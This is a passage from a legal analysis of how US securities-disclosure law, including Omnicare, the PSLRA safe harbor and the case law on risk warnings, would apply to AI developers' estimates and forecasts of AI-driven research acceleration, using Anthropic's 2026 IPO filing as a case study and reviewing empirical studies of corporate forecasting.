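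The buyers argued that both original figures were false. The court treated the figures as opinions rather than facts, because the value of goodwill depends on management's view of what a business is worth, and a loan reserve depends on management's judgment of which borrowers will repay. The buyers hadn't pointed to any objective standard, such as a market price, that Regions should have used. They therefore had to show that Regions didn't believe its own figures, and they hadn't alleged that.

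A financial crisis came between the two valuations, so holding Regions liable for the $6 billion difference would have punished it for failing to predict the crisis. It is still uncomfortable that a bank can be wrong by that much and owe its investors nothing. After *Omnicare*, buyers in a similar case could also ask how management had arrived at its figures and what it had left out.

An AI research multiplier is like a loan reserve in this respect, but is even harder to check. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but nobody can ever observe the research a developer would have done without AI. A count of merged code, by contrast, is a statement of fact, even if the developer puts "we believe" in front of it.

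The same appeals court considered omitted evidence in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi, a French drug company, had issued securities that would pay out more if US regulators approved its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada by March 2014. The company said publicly that it expected approval, but did not mention that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had repeatedly raised concerns about its trials, in which patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. The FDA rejected the drug in December 2013. It approved Lemtrada in November 2014 without asking for new trials, too late for investors to receive the higher payout.

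The court held that Sanofi had not misled the investors. A company that gives an optimistic opinion has no duty to disclose every fact that weighs against that opinion. The investors were sophisticated and knew that drug companies and the FDA argue throughout the approval process. The FDA had also publicly said that it preferred trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. Sanofi had never claimed that the agency was happy with the trials. If it had, its silence about the agency's criticism would have been much harder to defend.

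Sanofi's investors could have worked out the main objection themselves. Outsiders know much less about research at an AI company, especially after redactions like Anthropic's. A developer would therefore have a weaker defense than Sanofi had if a court asked what a reasonable reader would have assumed.

### The changing text of Anthropic's filing

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) follows one paragraph of Anthropic's registration statement through three versions. In the original filing of October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had failed to identify one in the past.

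The November 2 version also contained the phrase "may imminently meet". As Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports, that warning relied on internal estimates for future models, and Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.)

The warning lasted eight days, until November 10, when Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it had based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model.

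Anthropic had not yet sold any shares in the offering when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. The filing was still a draft, with 825 million shares on offer at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The next day, the company set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering, now complete, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

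These dates matter because Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it read when it took effect, which had to happen before Anthropic could sell the shares. Buyers can't base a Section 11 claim on a sentence that Anthropic had replaced by then. If the November 10 wording was still there when the statement took effect, Anthropic had told buyers before they paid that it had met the threshold.

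That determination is an opinion, and Anthropic disclosed only part of its basis. By Zinner's account, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Under *Omnicare*, this is a problem only if the missing details conflict with what investors would assume, for example if Anthropic had made no serious forecasts. Anthropic had evidently made some, since METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted from its assessment. Investors can't judge how good the forecasts were, but *Omnicare* doesn't entitle them to the details they would need to do so.

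*Anthropic警示* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions the skeptical view that such a filing is partly promotion, and that a company gains from telling investors it will soon have AI that improves itself. Anthropic may therefore have had a reason to overstate its acceleration to investors, even if it had a reason to understate it in a safety report, where a high number could bring new duties. Section 11 applies to both overstatements and understatements.

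### Warning of something that has already happened

Companies usually write risk warnings as possibilities, and "we may imminently meet the threshold" follows this pattern. If the event has already happened, such a warning can be literally true and still mislead readers. A federal judge in New York compared this to telling a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

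The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this idea to Google's parent company in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021). In March 2018, Google staff discovered that a flaw in the social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred investors to its earlier warnings that privacy and security problems *could* harm the business, and stated that there had been no material changes. The court held that investors could plausibly claim these reports were misleading, because describing a risk as purely hypothetical can imply that nothing has happened yet.

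*In re Facebook Securities Litigation* (2023) was a harder case. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data and that this could hurt its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data, but its business had not yet visibly suffered. Facebook argued that harm to the business was the risk it had warned about. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as something that might happen when it already had. One judge dissented on this point and read the warning as Facebook did.

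Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it about two weeks later, saying only that it should not have agreed to take it. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but did not endorse it, and courts elsewhere can still disagree. The appeals court in Cincinnati had taken a different view in 2015, in a case about the owner of KFC. It reasoned that risk warnings concern the future, so a reasonable investor wouldn't infer much from them about the present.

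The Ninth Circuit has the better argument when the company knows about the event and the warning leaves the reader thinking that it hasn't occurred. Its rule is harder to apply when a company has had many small incidents, as every large company has. If even a trivial breach made "hackers could breach our systems" misleading, companies would list hundreds of them and investors would learn less. The materiality requirement has to be the main safeguard against that.

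Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so Ninth Circuit decisions would probably bind a federal court hearing a case about its filing. The filing originally warned that Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. This had already happened at least once, so the warning had the same defect as Alphabet's. Anthropic corrected it a week later, before anyone bought a share, by adding the past failure.

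If the final text had kept "may imminently meet" even though Anthropic had already determined that it had met the threshold, the case would closely resemble *Alphabet*, and Anthropic would be in serious trouble. Its position would be worse than Alphabet's, because Alphabet's investors sued for fraud and had to show intent or recklessness, while buyers suing under Section 11 do not. Anthropic also could not have used the statutory safe harbor for forecasts, which excludes initial public offerings.

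The consequences are less clear if Anthropic had made no determination but had arguably already met the threshold, as Cotra was arguing in the week of the "may imminently meet" version. The policy, as Zinner quotes it, applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, so whether the company has met the threshold depends partly on what it believes. If the pace had doubled but nobody at Anthropic had noticed or expected it, the company would not have met the threshold, and "may imminently meet" would not have concealed anything.

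But the same clause makes the November 2 version look odd. If Anthropic already expected future models to bring a doubling, it had met the threshold by its own definition, so "imminent" was the wrong word. Perhaps its expectations firmed up over the following week, or it was still deciding whether they were firm enough to count. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic did say it was still assessing the data. A court would need internal forecasts and emails from those eight days to choose between them, but it wouldn't have to measure the speed of research.

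### Saying nothing

A company worried about these cases might leave the subject out. Whether silence protects it depends on which law the investors sue under. Macquarie, the company in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil for customers. An international rule adopted in 2016 was going to restrict the sulfur in ships' fuel from 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule with investors. When it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage space, its shares fell by about 41%.

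Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. It argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat as a known trend. The Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to speak. Investors suing under that part must show that the company told a *half-truth*, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

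The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which expressly covers the omission of a fact that the company was "required" to state. SEC rules require a registration statement to describe the main risks of the investment, as well as known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. So if Anthropic had left out AI-driven acceleration, buyers could have sued without identifying a sentence that the omission made misleading, but they would still have had to show that the rules required disclosure. They could have pointed to Anthropic's plans for the threshold, which include ambitious security research and recording critical AI development activity. Those plans could be expensive, though perhaps not for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A better argument might be that faster research affects how soon Anthropic has new products to sell.

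### "Not yet by a factor of 2" as a statement to investors

Suppose that Anthropic had copied "not yet by a factor of 2" from its August report into the registration statement.

That phrase doesn't include "we believe", so a buyer would call it a statement of fact, but *Fait* suggests a court would treat it as an opinion. The speedup depends on judgment at least as much as a loan reserve does, and it can't be compared with a market price or other objective standard. Buyers would then have to use one of the routes to liability in *Omnicare*.

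They would struggle to prove that Anthropic didn't believe the statement, since its private central estimate was below 2. According to Zinner, METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

An embedded false fact is no easier to find. The August report also stated that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", which is closer to a checkable fact than the overall judgment. METR's figure of 1.97 is just under 2, so it doesn't contradict that statement.

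Anthropic would be vulnerable over what it omitted about the basis for its opinion. It had conceded privately that the true factor might be above 2, and an investor who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have assumed more confidence than that. The concession was also the company's own considered view, so it isn't comparable to one junior lawyer's doubts. Anthropic would reply, citing *Sanofi*, that it needn't publish every reason for doubt and that it had given readers some warning. Webull reports that Anthropic said in August it had become less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. If that caveat appeared beside the statement, a court would probably side with Anthropic; otherwise, the buyers would have a reasonable case.

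Investors would also need to have lost money. Section 11 damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, so someone who paid $83 and sold at $60 before suing could claim at most $23 a share. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's research was faster than it had admitted. The share price would then rise and they would have nothing to claim, even though the same understatement could badly mislead a safety regulator.

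Timing would be the greatest danger for Anthropic. In a registration statement, the August statement would have been judged as of mid-November, after the company had determined that it had met its threshold. The August statement and the determination can both be true, because the determination relied on expected progress and the August figure described AI's effect on research at the time. But an investor who read "not yet by a factor of 2" with no mention of the determination would have concluded that Anthropic still considered itself below the threshold. Anthropic had by then decided otherwise, and under *Omnicare* this is the kind of omission that makes a sincere opinion misleading.

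## The US safe harbor for listed companies' forecasts

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so its forecasts fall under a more lenient rule than they did during the offering. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) gives listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. It protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong, and in some federal courts it can protect a forecast the company never believed. It does not cover an estimate of something that has already happened, such as last quarter's AI research multiplier.

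### From discouraging forecasts to protecting them

For about its first forty years, the SEC kept forecasts out of company filings. Its staff considered them unreliable and worried that ordinary investors would trust any number in an official document. But people buy shares for a company's future profits, and companies were already giving forecasts to analysts in private. The SEC changed its policy in the 1970s. Many companies still avoided forecasts because investors could sue over any that didn't come true, according to *Special Circumstances and Issues*, a chapter on disclosure law.

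The SEC responded in 1979 with Rule 175. Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a forecast is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made or reaffirmed it "without a reasonable basis" or disclosed it "other than in good faith". This good-faith safe harbor puts the burden of proof on the accuser. It protects an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, but not one that the company didn't believe or that it reached by a method with no reasonable basis.

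In *Wielgos v. Commonwealth Edison* (1989), the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule to a utility that had sold shares using documents that estimated the cost of its unfinished nuclear reactors. The estimates were too low, as the utility's earlier ones had been. The court still protected them, partly because professional investors knew that utilities kept revising such figures upward.

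Rule 175 has two weaknesses for companies. It covers forecasts in documents filed with the SEC, so it doesn't protect an executive who gives a new forecast in a phone call with analysts. And whether a forecast had a reasonable basis depends on what the company's staff knew and did, which a judge can seldom decide before investors who sue have gone through the company's documents. That review is expensive, so a company with a good defense may prefer to settle.

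By the early 1990s, technology companies in particular were complaining that investors sued whenever their shares fell sharply. Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress* (1996), a law firm's note from the time, explains that many in Congress considered a large number of these suits frivolous. Congress passed the PSLRA to reduce them. President Clinton vetoed the bill, partly because he thought Congress's published explanation of it weakened the requirement for cautionary language, but Congress overrode the veto in December 1995.

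### What the 1995 Act protects

The U.S. Code defines forward-looking statements to include projections of revenue, profit and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations, and statements of future economic performance. The definition also covers the assumptions "underlying or relating to" any of these. Without that clause, an investor who couldn't sue over a sales forecast could sue over the price assumption behind it.

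A forecast of the AI research multiplier doesn't fit the list perfectly, because the speed of research isn't a financial item. A court would probably count it as a plan or objective for future operations, especially if the company linked it to a schedule for new products. A bare prediction that research will get faster is less certain to qualify. The SEC can add other kinds of projections or estimates to the list by rule.

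When an investor sues over a forecast, the company can win in any of three ways. It can show that it identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ from the forecast. It can show that the forecast was immaterial. It also wins if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

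Actual knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, which is enough in an ordinary securities fraud case. A neighboring section of the Code, on how defendants share the damages, specifies that reckless conduct does not count as a knowing violation. The safe harbor has no such sentence, but courts also read its "actual knowledge" to exclude recklessness.

If the company is the defendant, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Suppose every analyst at a developer expects the research speedup multiplier to reach 2.3 by March, and the chief executive approves a public forecast of 1.8 without asking them. The company can then use the actual-knowledge protection, because the chief executive did not know the forecast was misleading. The Act has no provision for executives who deliberately avoid finding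 out.

The Act also helps companies end a suit early. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the case must consider the company's written warnings, as long as nobody seriously disputes what they were. If the company later asks for judgment based on the safe harbor, the court must pause the search through its documents, except for material about whether the safe harbor applies. Executives who give a forecast aloud don't have to recite every risk. They can say that it is a forecast, warn that results might differ, and refer listeners to a written document with the details. The Act doesn't require companies to update a forecast when circumstances change.

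The safe harbor applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer. It also excludes penny stock issuers and companies that have broken certain securities laws in the previous three years. Financial statements prepared under US accounting rules are excluded too, even though they contain many forecasts. The loan reserves in the *Fait* case were forecasts of this kind, so the bank could not have used the PSLRA to defend them.

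Rule 175 fills part of this gap. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers forecasts in a registration statement by a company that doesn't yet file regular reports. Anthropic could therefore have used Rule 175, but not the PSLRA, to defend a forecast in its offering documents. The forecast would have needed a reasonable basis, and cautionary language alone would not have been enough. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), another law firm's guide, warns companies that the defenses "are not always interchangeable".

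The PSLRA's safe harbor works only in private lawsuits under the securities laws, which is the most important point for anyone who wants to copy it. The SEC can still penalize a company for a forecast that no investor could sue over, and prosecutors can still bring charges.

### Can a company warn its way out of a lie?

The Act joins its protections with "or", so a company that gives meaningful warnings doesn't also have to show that it believed its forecast. Courts have had to decide whether Congress intended this result.

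*Harris v. Ivax* (1999) was one of the first appeals to consider how specific a company's warnings must be. Ivax, a generic drug maker in Miami, announced in September 1996 that it expected to lose about $43 million that quarter, and listed the reasons. The actual loss was $179 million, including a $104 million write-down of goodwill. Investors complained that the list hadn't mentioned a possible write-down. The federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled for Ivax, holding that a warning need not name the exact problem that later occurs, as long as it alerts investors to risks of similar significance. The court added that if the warnings are good enough, the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant.

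The Ninth Circuit agreed in *In re Cutera Securities Litigation* (2010). Cutera made lasers for cosmetic treatments and missed its sales forecasts for 2007. Investors alleged that its managers had known about problems with the junior sales staff. They argued that a company with actual knowledge should lose the safe harbor no matter how carefully it worded its warnings. The court rejected that argument and held that meaningful warnings are enough.

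The text and its history support that reading. Warnings would accomplish nothing if they protected only people who lacked actual knowledge, because those people are already safe without them. The members of Congress who negotiated the final bill wrote that courts should not examine the speaker's state of mind when a company relies on its warnings. Their reason was that a judge can compare a forecast with the warnings next to it in an afternoon, but finding out what executives believed takes months of reading their emails.

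Critics reply that this gives companies a license to lie. An investor who reads that sales "may disappoint" will think of it as a possibility, even if management already knows that sales will disappoint. The warning might even make the forecast sound more careful than it was. The federal appeals court in Boston wrote in *In re Stone & Webster* (2005) that Congress had, within limits, granted a "license to defraud".

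Those limits depend mostly on the word "meaningful". In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Chicago appeals court considered a case against Baxter, a medical supplier that had forecast strong growth for 2002. Its shares fell from $43 to $32 in July, when its results disappointed analysts. Investors alleged that Baxter had known of several problems when it made the forecast, including the closure of two low-cost factories and a sterility failure that had forced it to destroy several batches of a major product. Baxter had not changed its warnings as these problems developed.

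Judge Frank Easterbrook let the suit continue. Baxter had to warn about the risks it considered most important at the time, and without seeing its internal documents the court couldn't tell whether it had. The company didn't have to predict exactly what would go wrong, or publish its assumptions, methods or confidence intervals.

This took away much of the benefit of an early dismissal, and some lawyers predicted that companies would stop making forecasts. About two years later, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss wrote that those fears had not come true. In that lawyer's view, *Asher* arose in a narrow context, and a company could still avoid the search through its documents if its warnings had named the risk that materialized.

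*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows how the protections work separately. American Express lost $182 million on risky debt in the first quarter of 2001. In May it told investors it expected substantially lower losses for the rest of the year. In July it announced a charge of $826 million. The appeals court in New York found the company's warnings too vague to be meaningful, and noted that it had kept the same wording after receiving worse news internally. American Express still won because the investors hadn't given the court enough reason to think its executives knew in May that the forecast was false.

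The judges were uneasy about the Act and suggested that Congress clarify it. They asked whether the safe harbor could protect a company whose warnings left out a major risk it knew about. If not, a court has to find out what the company knew before deciding whether the warnings were meaningful, although the negotiators had written that state of mind shouldn't matter. Congress has not amended the safe harbor to answer the question.

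The appeals court in Washington gave a partial answer in *In re Harman* (2015). Harman's executives spoke optimistically about sales of its portable car navigation devices, but investors alleged that much of the inventory was already obsolete. The court let the suit proceed because a company can't meaningfully warn that a business might deteriorate when it already has. This is similar to the rule in the *Alphabet* case about risk warnings that describe a past event as a possibility.

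After *Asher* and *Harman*, a company that is hiding specific bad news has a hard time using the safe harbor. If a developer forecasts a multiplier of 2 by March while knowing that a chip delivery will be six months late, it can't rely on a warning that chip shortages "could" slow its research.

But a forecast of the multiplier can be dishonest without any such event to hide. Suppose the chief executive of the developer whose analysts expect 2.3 has read their work but publishes 1.8 anyway. The warnings next to the forecast accurately describe every important uncertainty, such as the supply of chips and the weakness of staff surveys, but they don't disclose that the company doesn't believe the number. Disbelief isn't a factor that could cause the results to differ, so the warnings don't seem to have omitted one. Under *Cutera*, investors probably couldn't hold this developer liable, even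 though it lied. The license to lie is therefore widest for judgmental figures like this one, where a company can conceal its view without concealing anything else.

The table shows how the four kinds of error from the officer's form apply to a forecast, assuming that the forecast fits the Act's definition and that any warnings name the important risks.

| Protection | Data error | Disbelieved figure | Baseless method | Honest miss |
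|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 175 | Protected only if the forecast still had a reasonable basis | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| PSLRA, meaningful warnings | Protected | Protected in courts that follow *Cutera* | Protected unless the company hid a known problem with the method | Protected |
| PSLRA, no actual knowledge | Protected unless an executive officer knew | Protected only if no executive officer knew | Protected unless an executive officer knew the forecast had no basis | Protected |

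### Forecasts with facts inside them

Companies rarely publish a forecast without explaining why they expect it to come true, and the explanation usually includes claims about the present. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the safe harbor also covers those claims.

Quality Systems sold software for medical records. In 2011 and 2012 its executives forecast strong growth in revenue and earnings, and told investors that the company's pipeline of prospective sales was at record levels. Investors alleged that the pipeline was shrinking and that the executives had access to internal reports showing this. The company argued that its remarks about the pipeline were part of its forecasts.

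The court disagreed. It treated the growth forecasts as forward-looking, but the state of the pipeline as a present fact, which the safe harbor does not protect. The false description of the pipeline also weakened the company's defense of its forecasts, because the court thought that almost no warning about the growth targets would have been adequate unless it admitted that the pipeline was not as described.

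The court in *Harris* treated a mixed statement differently. Ivax's list of reasons mixed assumptions about the future with known facts, but the court protected the whole list. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Ivax's investors complained that the list left out an item, whereas those who sued Quality Systems identified a specific false claim. The court in *Harris* left room for a suit over a false fact in such a list.

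The safe harbor can protect a company's goal even though announcing a goal implies that present conditions make it achievable. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), investors argued that Tesla had misrepresented present conditions when it said in 2017 that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Tesla reached that rate about six months late, and the investors alleged that employees had told Elon Musk, its chief executive, that the goal was impossible. The Ninth Circuit held that "on track" was part of the goal, and that the safe harbor would be worthless if investors could sue over the optimism in every plan. It would not have protected a false claim about a specific present fact, such as whether a production line was already running.

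The same argument shows why an investor can't avoid *Cutera* by using the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare* to argue that "we expect" is a statement of present fact about what the company believes. If that were enough to remove the safe harbor, almost every forecast the company didn't believe would lose its protection. Congress wrote the actual-knowledge provision for forecasts whose speakers may have known them to be false, so it must have regarded these as forward-looking statements too.

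### "Our multiplier last quarter was 1.9" and "we expect it to pass 2 by March"

Suppose that a listed developer puts both sentences in its next quarterly report.

The first statement, a speedup of 1.9, describes a past period, so it isn't a projection, plan or statement of future performance, even though it is uncertain. If the company didn't believe that figure, and its analysts had estimated 2.1, cautionary language would not help under the PSLRA. The company would have to defend the figure as an ordinary statement. An honest developer with a decent method would still have good defenses. Courts would probably treat 1.9 as an opinion, and investors suing for fraud must show intent or recklessness, though recklessness is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

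The second sentence is a forecast, and the safe harbor probably covers it. A warning that "AI is a fast-moving field and actual results may differ" would be too general. The formula behind the officer's figure gives a multiplier of 2 when labor uplift reaches about 3.5, up from 3.2 in the last survey. The company could warn that reaching 2 depends on its staff continuing to gain from AI at the present rate, that surveys have overstated such gains before, and that researchers may run short of computing power. It could add that if labor matters slightly less or more than it assumes, an uplift of 3.5 would give a multiplier between 1.9 and 2.1. *Asher* doesn't require that last detail, but readers would learn more from it than from the other warnings.

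If the company repeats the survey figure of 3.2 in its explanation, it is stating a present fact. Under *Quality Systems*, the safe harbor wouldn't cover an error in that figure, and the error would also weaken any warnings that rely on it.

A company might try to bring the 1.9 inside the safe harbor by writing "assuming that our multiplier is now 1.9, we expect it to pass 2 by March". The argument has some basis, because the Act covers assumptions and nobody can observe the present multiplier, so the 1.9 is an assumption in ordinary English. But if the company elsewhere presents 1.9 as its finding for last quarter, a court would probably separate the finding from the forecast, because otherwise any company could protect a doubtful claim about the present by attaching a prediction to it.

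Anthropic's own wording raises a similar problem. If the company repeats in its first annual report that it has determined that it met its acceleration threshold, it will be describing something it has already done, but the determination will be based on expectations for future models, which are forward-looking. A court would have to consider the determination and the expectations separately.

An evaluator's report might get some protection too. The Act's definition includes a report by an outside reviewer that a company has retained, to the extent that it assesses one of the company's forecasts. METR's assessment of Anthropic was mostly about past progress, and METR took no payment for it, so a court might not consider METR "retained". A developer that wanted protection for an evaluator's comments on its forecasts would have to arrange the relationship differently, which might make the evaluator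 less independent.

Even the forecast about March is harder to test than most. A company's accounts eventually show whether its revenue forecast was right, but no such check exists for the multiplier, so investors would mostly have to compare the forecast with the developer's own later estimate. A developer that skews both numbers in the same direction may never appear to have missed its forecast.

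If the developer gives the same two sentences to an AI regulator on a certified form, the PSLRA protects neither sentence from the regulator, because a penalty for a false certification is a government action under a different law. Investors might still sue over the form if it became public, and the safe harbor could then help protect the forecast.

### Proposals to widen the safe harbor

The SEC does not appear to have formally proposed a wider safe harbor for forecasts in 2025 or 2026, although its chair, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public. Dunshee (2026), a lawyer at Cooley, lists the agency's five main rulemakings as of June 2026. They would make reporting less frequent and offerings easier, among other things, but her summary includes no change to the liability standard for forecasts. The SEC's (2026) proposal to allow half-yearly reports would amend Rule 175, but this is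 probably a technical change, since the rule refers to the quarterly form.

In a February speech, Atkins proposed a different kind of safe harbor, which would protect companies that leave out the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most companies (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, 2026). This would shorten the lists of risks in annual reports but do little for a developer whose main risk is specific to its own research.

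In May, Atkins asked the SEC's staff to recommend changes to the process for initial public offerings and invited the public to comment. His speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, did not mention forecasts, but the law firm Sidley Austin discussed them in its reply, *IPO Modernization* (2026). Sidley wrote that companies going public generally withhold the projections their own managers use, because they fear strict liability under Section 11. It asked the SEC to apply a standard like the PSLRA's to these projections, and supported having Congress extend the Act itself.

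Sidley also suggested a rule under which a forecast made in good faith, with a reasonable basis and suitable warnings, would satisfy the due diligence defense. The rule would help directors and underwriters, but not the company, which doesn't have that defense under Section 11.

Investors have reason to be wary of these changes. A company going public has no record of past forecasts to compare with new ones, and its owners are about to sell shares at a price that an optimistic forecast could raise. This concern led the SEC to adopt rules in 2024 that deny the safe harbor to companies that go public by merging with a listed shell company. Extravagant projections had become common in those mergers.

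In September 2025, the SEC announced that a company's rules may require shareholders to take securities claims to arbitration instead of court. Atkins also described this change, which could matter more than a wider safe harbor. Where companies adopt such rules, courts will decide less often what counts as a meaningful warning.

The SEC could extend the safe harbor to estimates of AI acceleration without waiting for Congress. The SEC (1996) proposed a similar extension, applying the new safe harbor to disclosures about market risk, in which companies estimate how much they could lose if interest rates or prices moved. The final rule, adopted the following year, treats most of that information as forward-looking, except for historical facts such as the terms of a contract. A comparable rule for AI developers could protect a forecast of the multiplier, and perhaps the present estimate behind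 it, but not survey results or code counts. But the SEC can grant exemptions only from the securities laws, so a developer that certifies its multiplier to another agency would need a safe harbor in the law that requires the certification.

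## Do companies forecast less when errors cost more?

A safe harbor makes sense if fear of lawsuits would otherwise stop companies from giving honest estimates. Congress believed in 1995 that it would, and accounting researchers have been testing that belief ever since, mostly on earnings forecasts, which US companies can choose whether to publish. Legal risk could change whether a company forecasts, how precise its forecasts are, or how accurate they turn out to be. These can change independently. For example, a company worried about lawsuits might replace "$2.10 a share" with "between $1.80 and $2.40", which is less precise but no less accurate.

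Companies forecast less precisely after investors sue them. Researchers disagree about whether legal risk reduces the number of forecasts, partly because staying quiet about bad news is also risky. In studies of established companies, forecast accuracy hardly changes. But one group of newly listed companies, which lawyers widely thought had safe-harbor protection, published projections that were far too optimistic.

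### More forecasts after the 1995 Act

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the PSLRA. More of them forecast their earnings or sales after the Act, and the average number of forecasts rose. An early version of the study used 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, according to Newswise. Forecast errors did not change significantly in size or direction, so there was no sign that companies used their new protection to exaggerate.

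The safe harbor applied to all these companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Technology was also booming in 1996, and companies with good news may forecast more whatever the law. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that forecasting increased most among the companies that had been at greatest risk of a suit, as one would expect if the Act caused the increase. But companies at high risk of a suit tend to have volatile shares, and a boom might also have affected them more than others.

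The Act also made securities suits harder to bring in general, so the study can't isolate the effect of the safe harbor. And it seems to have changed which companies investors sued. Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, found that executives' actual share sales helped explain allegations of insider trading after the Act, but not before it. If suits had become better targeted at real misconduct, an honest company that missed its forecast had less to fear for that reason too.

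Canadian companies faced far fewer shareholder suits than American ones while doing business in a similar environment. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002), in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, found that Canadian companies forecast their earnings more often, more precisely and further ahead. This fits the idea that lawsuits discourage forecasting, although the two countries differ in other ways, such as the size of their companies and what investors expect to hear.

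### After a lawsuit

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies that had been sued, using 827 class actions over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005, when the safe harbor was already in force.

After being sued, companies became less likely to forecast their earnings or to hold a conference call about them. Those that still forecast looked less far ahead, gave numbers less often, and used wider ranges when they did. Their forecasts were about as accurate as before. Rogers and Van Buskirk used the year before the period covered by the suit as the baseline for accuracy, so the disputed forecasts did not distort it. The changes seem to have left investors less informed, since the companies' later results surprised them more.

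This is the best evidence that legal trouble makes companies vague. However, investors usually sue after bad news has sunk the share price, and bad news may also make a business harder to predict. The steady accuracy of the forecasts suggests that these companies could forecast as well as before, but they may have stopped giving the ones they were most likely to get wrong. In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, Lowry (2009) accepted that disclosure fell after a suit but questioned what this showed about managers' beliefs.

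Although forecasts fell overall, companies that investors sued in the 2000s and early 2010s warned of bad news more often and earlier, while cutting back on forecasts of good news.

### Why silence can be risky

A company might warn investors early because waiting can increase the losses they could sue over. Suppose it learns in January that its quarter will be terrible, three months before its results are due. If it says nothing, investors buy 10 million of its shares in the meantime, each for $5 more than they would pay if they knew. Those buyers lose $50 million when the results come out, and they may sue. If the company warns investors after a week, the loss is under $4 million.

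*Macquarie* protects pure silence, but a company that talks to investors every few months has usually said something that its later silence makes misleading.

So a company may fear being sued for what it left out as well as for what it got wrong. Robinson, Skinner and Wang, who study sustainability reporting, call the second risk "misrepresentation risk". They conclude from earlier research that both fears affect forecasting, and that which has the stronger effect depends on the circumstances.

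A 1999 ruling about the computer maker Silicon Graphics let researchers test this. The Ninth Circuit decided that investors suing for fraud had to present facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", whereas ordinary recklessness was enough in other parts of the country. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes how Joel Houston and three colleagues matched 467 companies in the nine western states covered by the ruling with 467 similar companies elsewhere, and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after.

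Class actions fell by 50% more in the western states than elsewhere. Forecasting there also declined, though it should have increased if lawsuits mainly discourage companies from forecasting. Western companies became about 6% less likely to issue at least one forecast in a year. Before the ruling, western and other companies issued about the same number of forecasts. Three years after it, western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5.

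The dot-com crash can't easily explain all of the changes in forecasting. It came soon after the ruling and might have hit western technology companies hardest, giving them another reason to forecast less. But western companies became more likely to forecast again after the Supreme Court imposed a more uniform national standard in 2007. Houston's team also found a decline in forecasting in Nevada after the state made its companies harder to sue in 2001.

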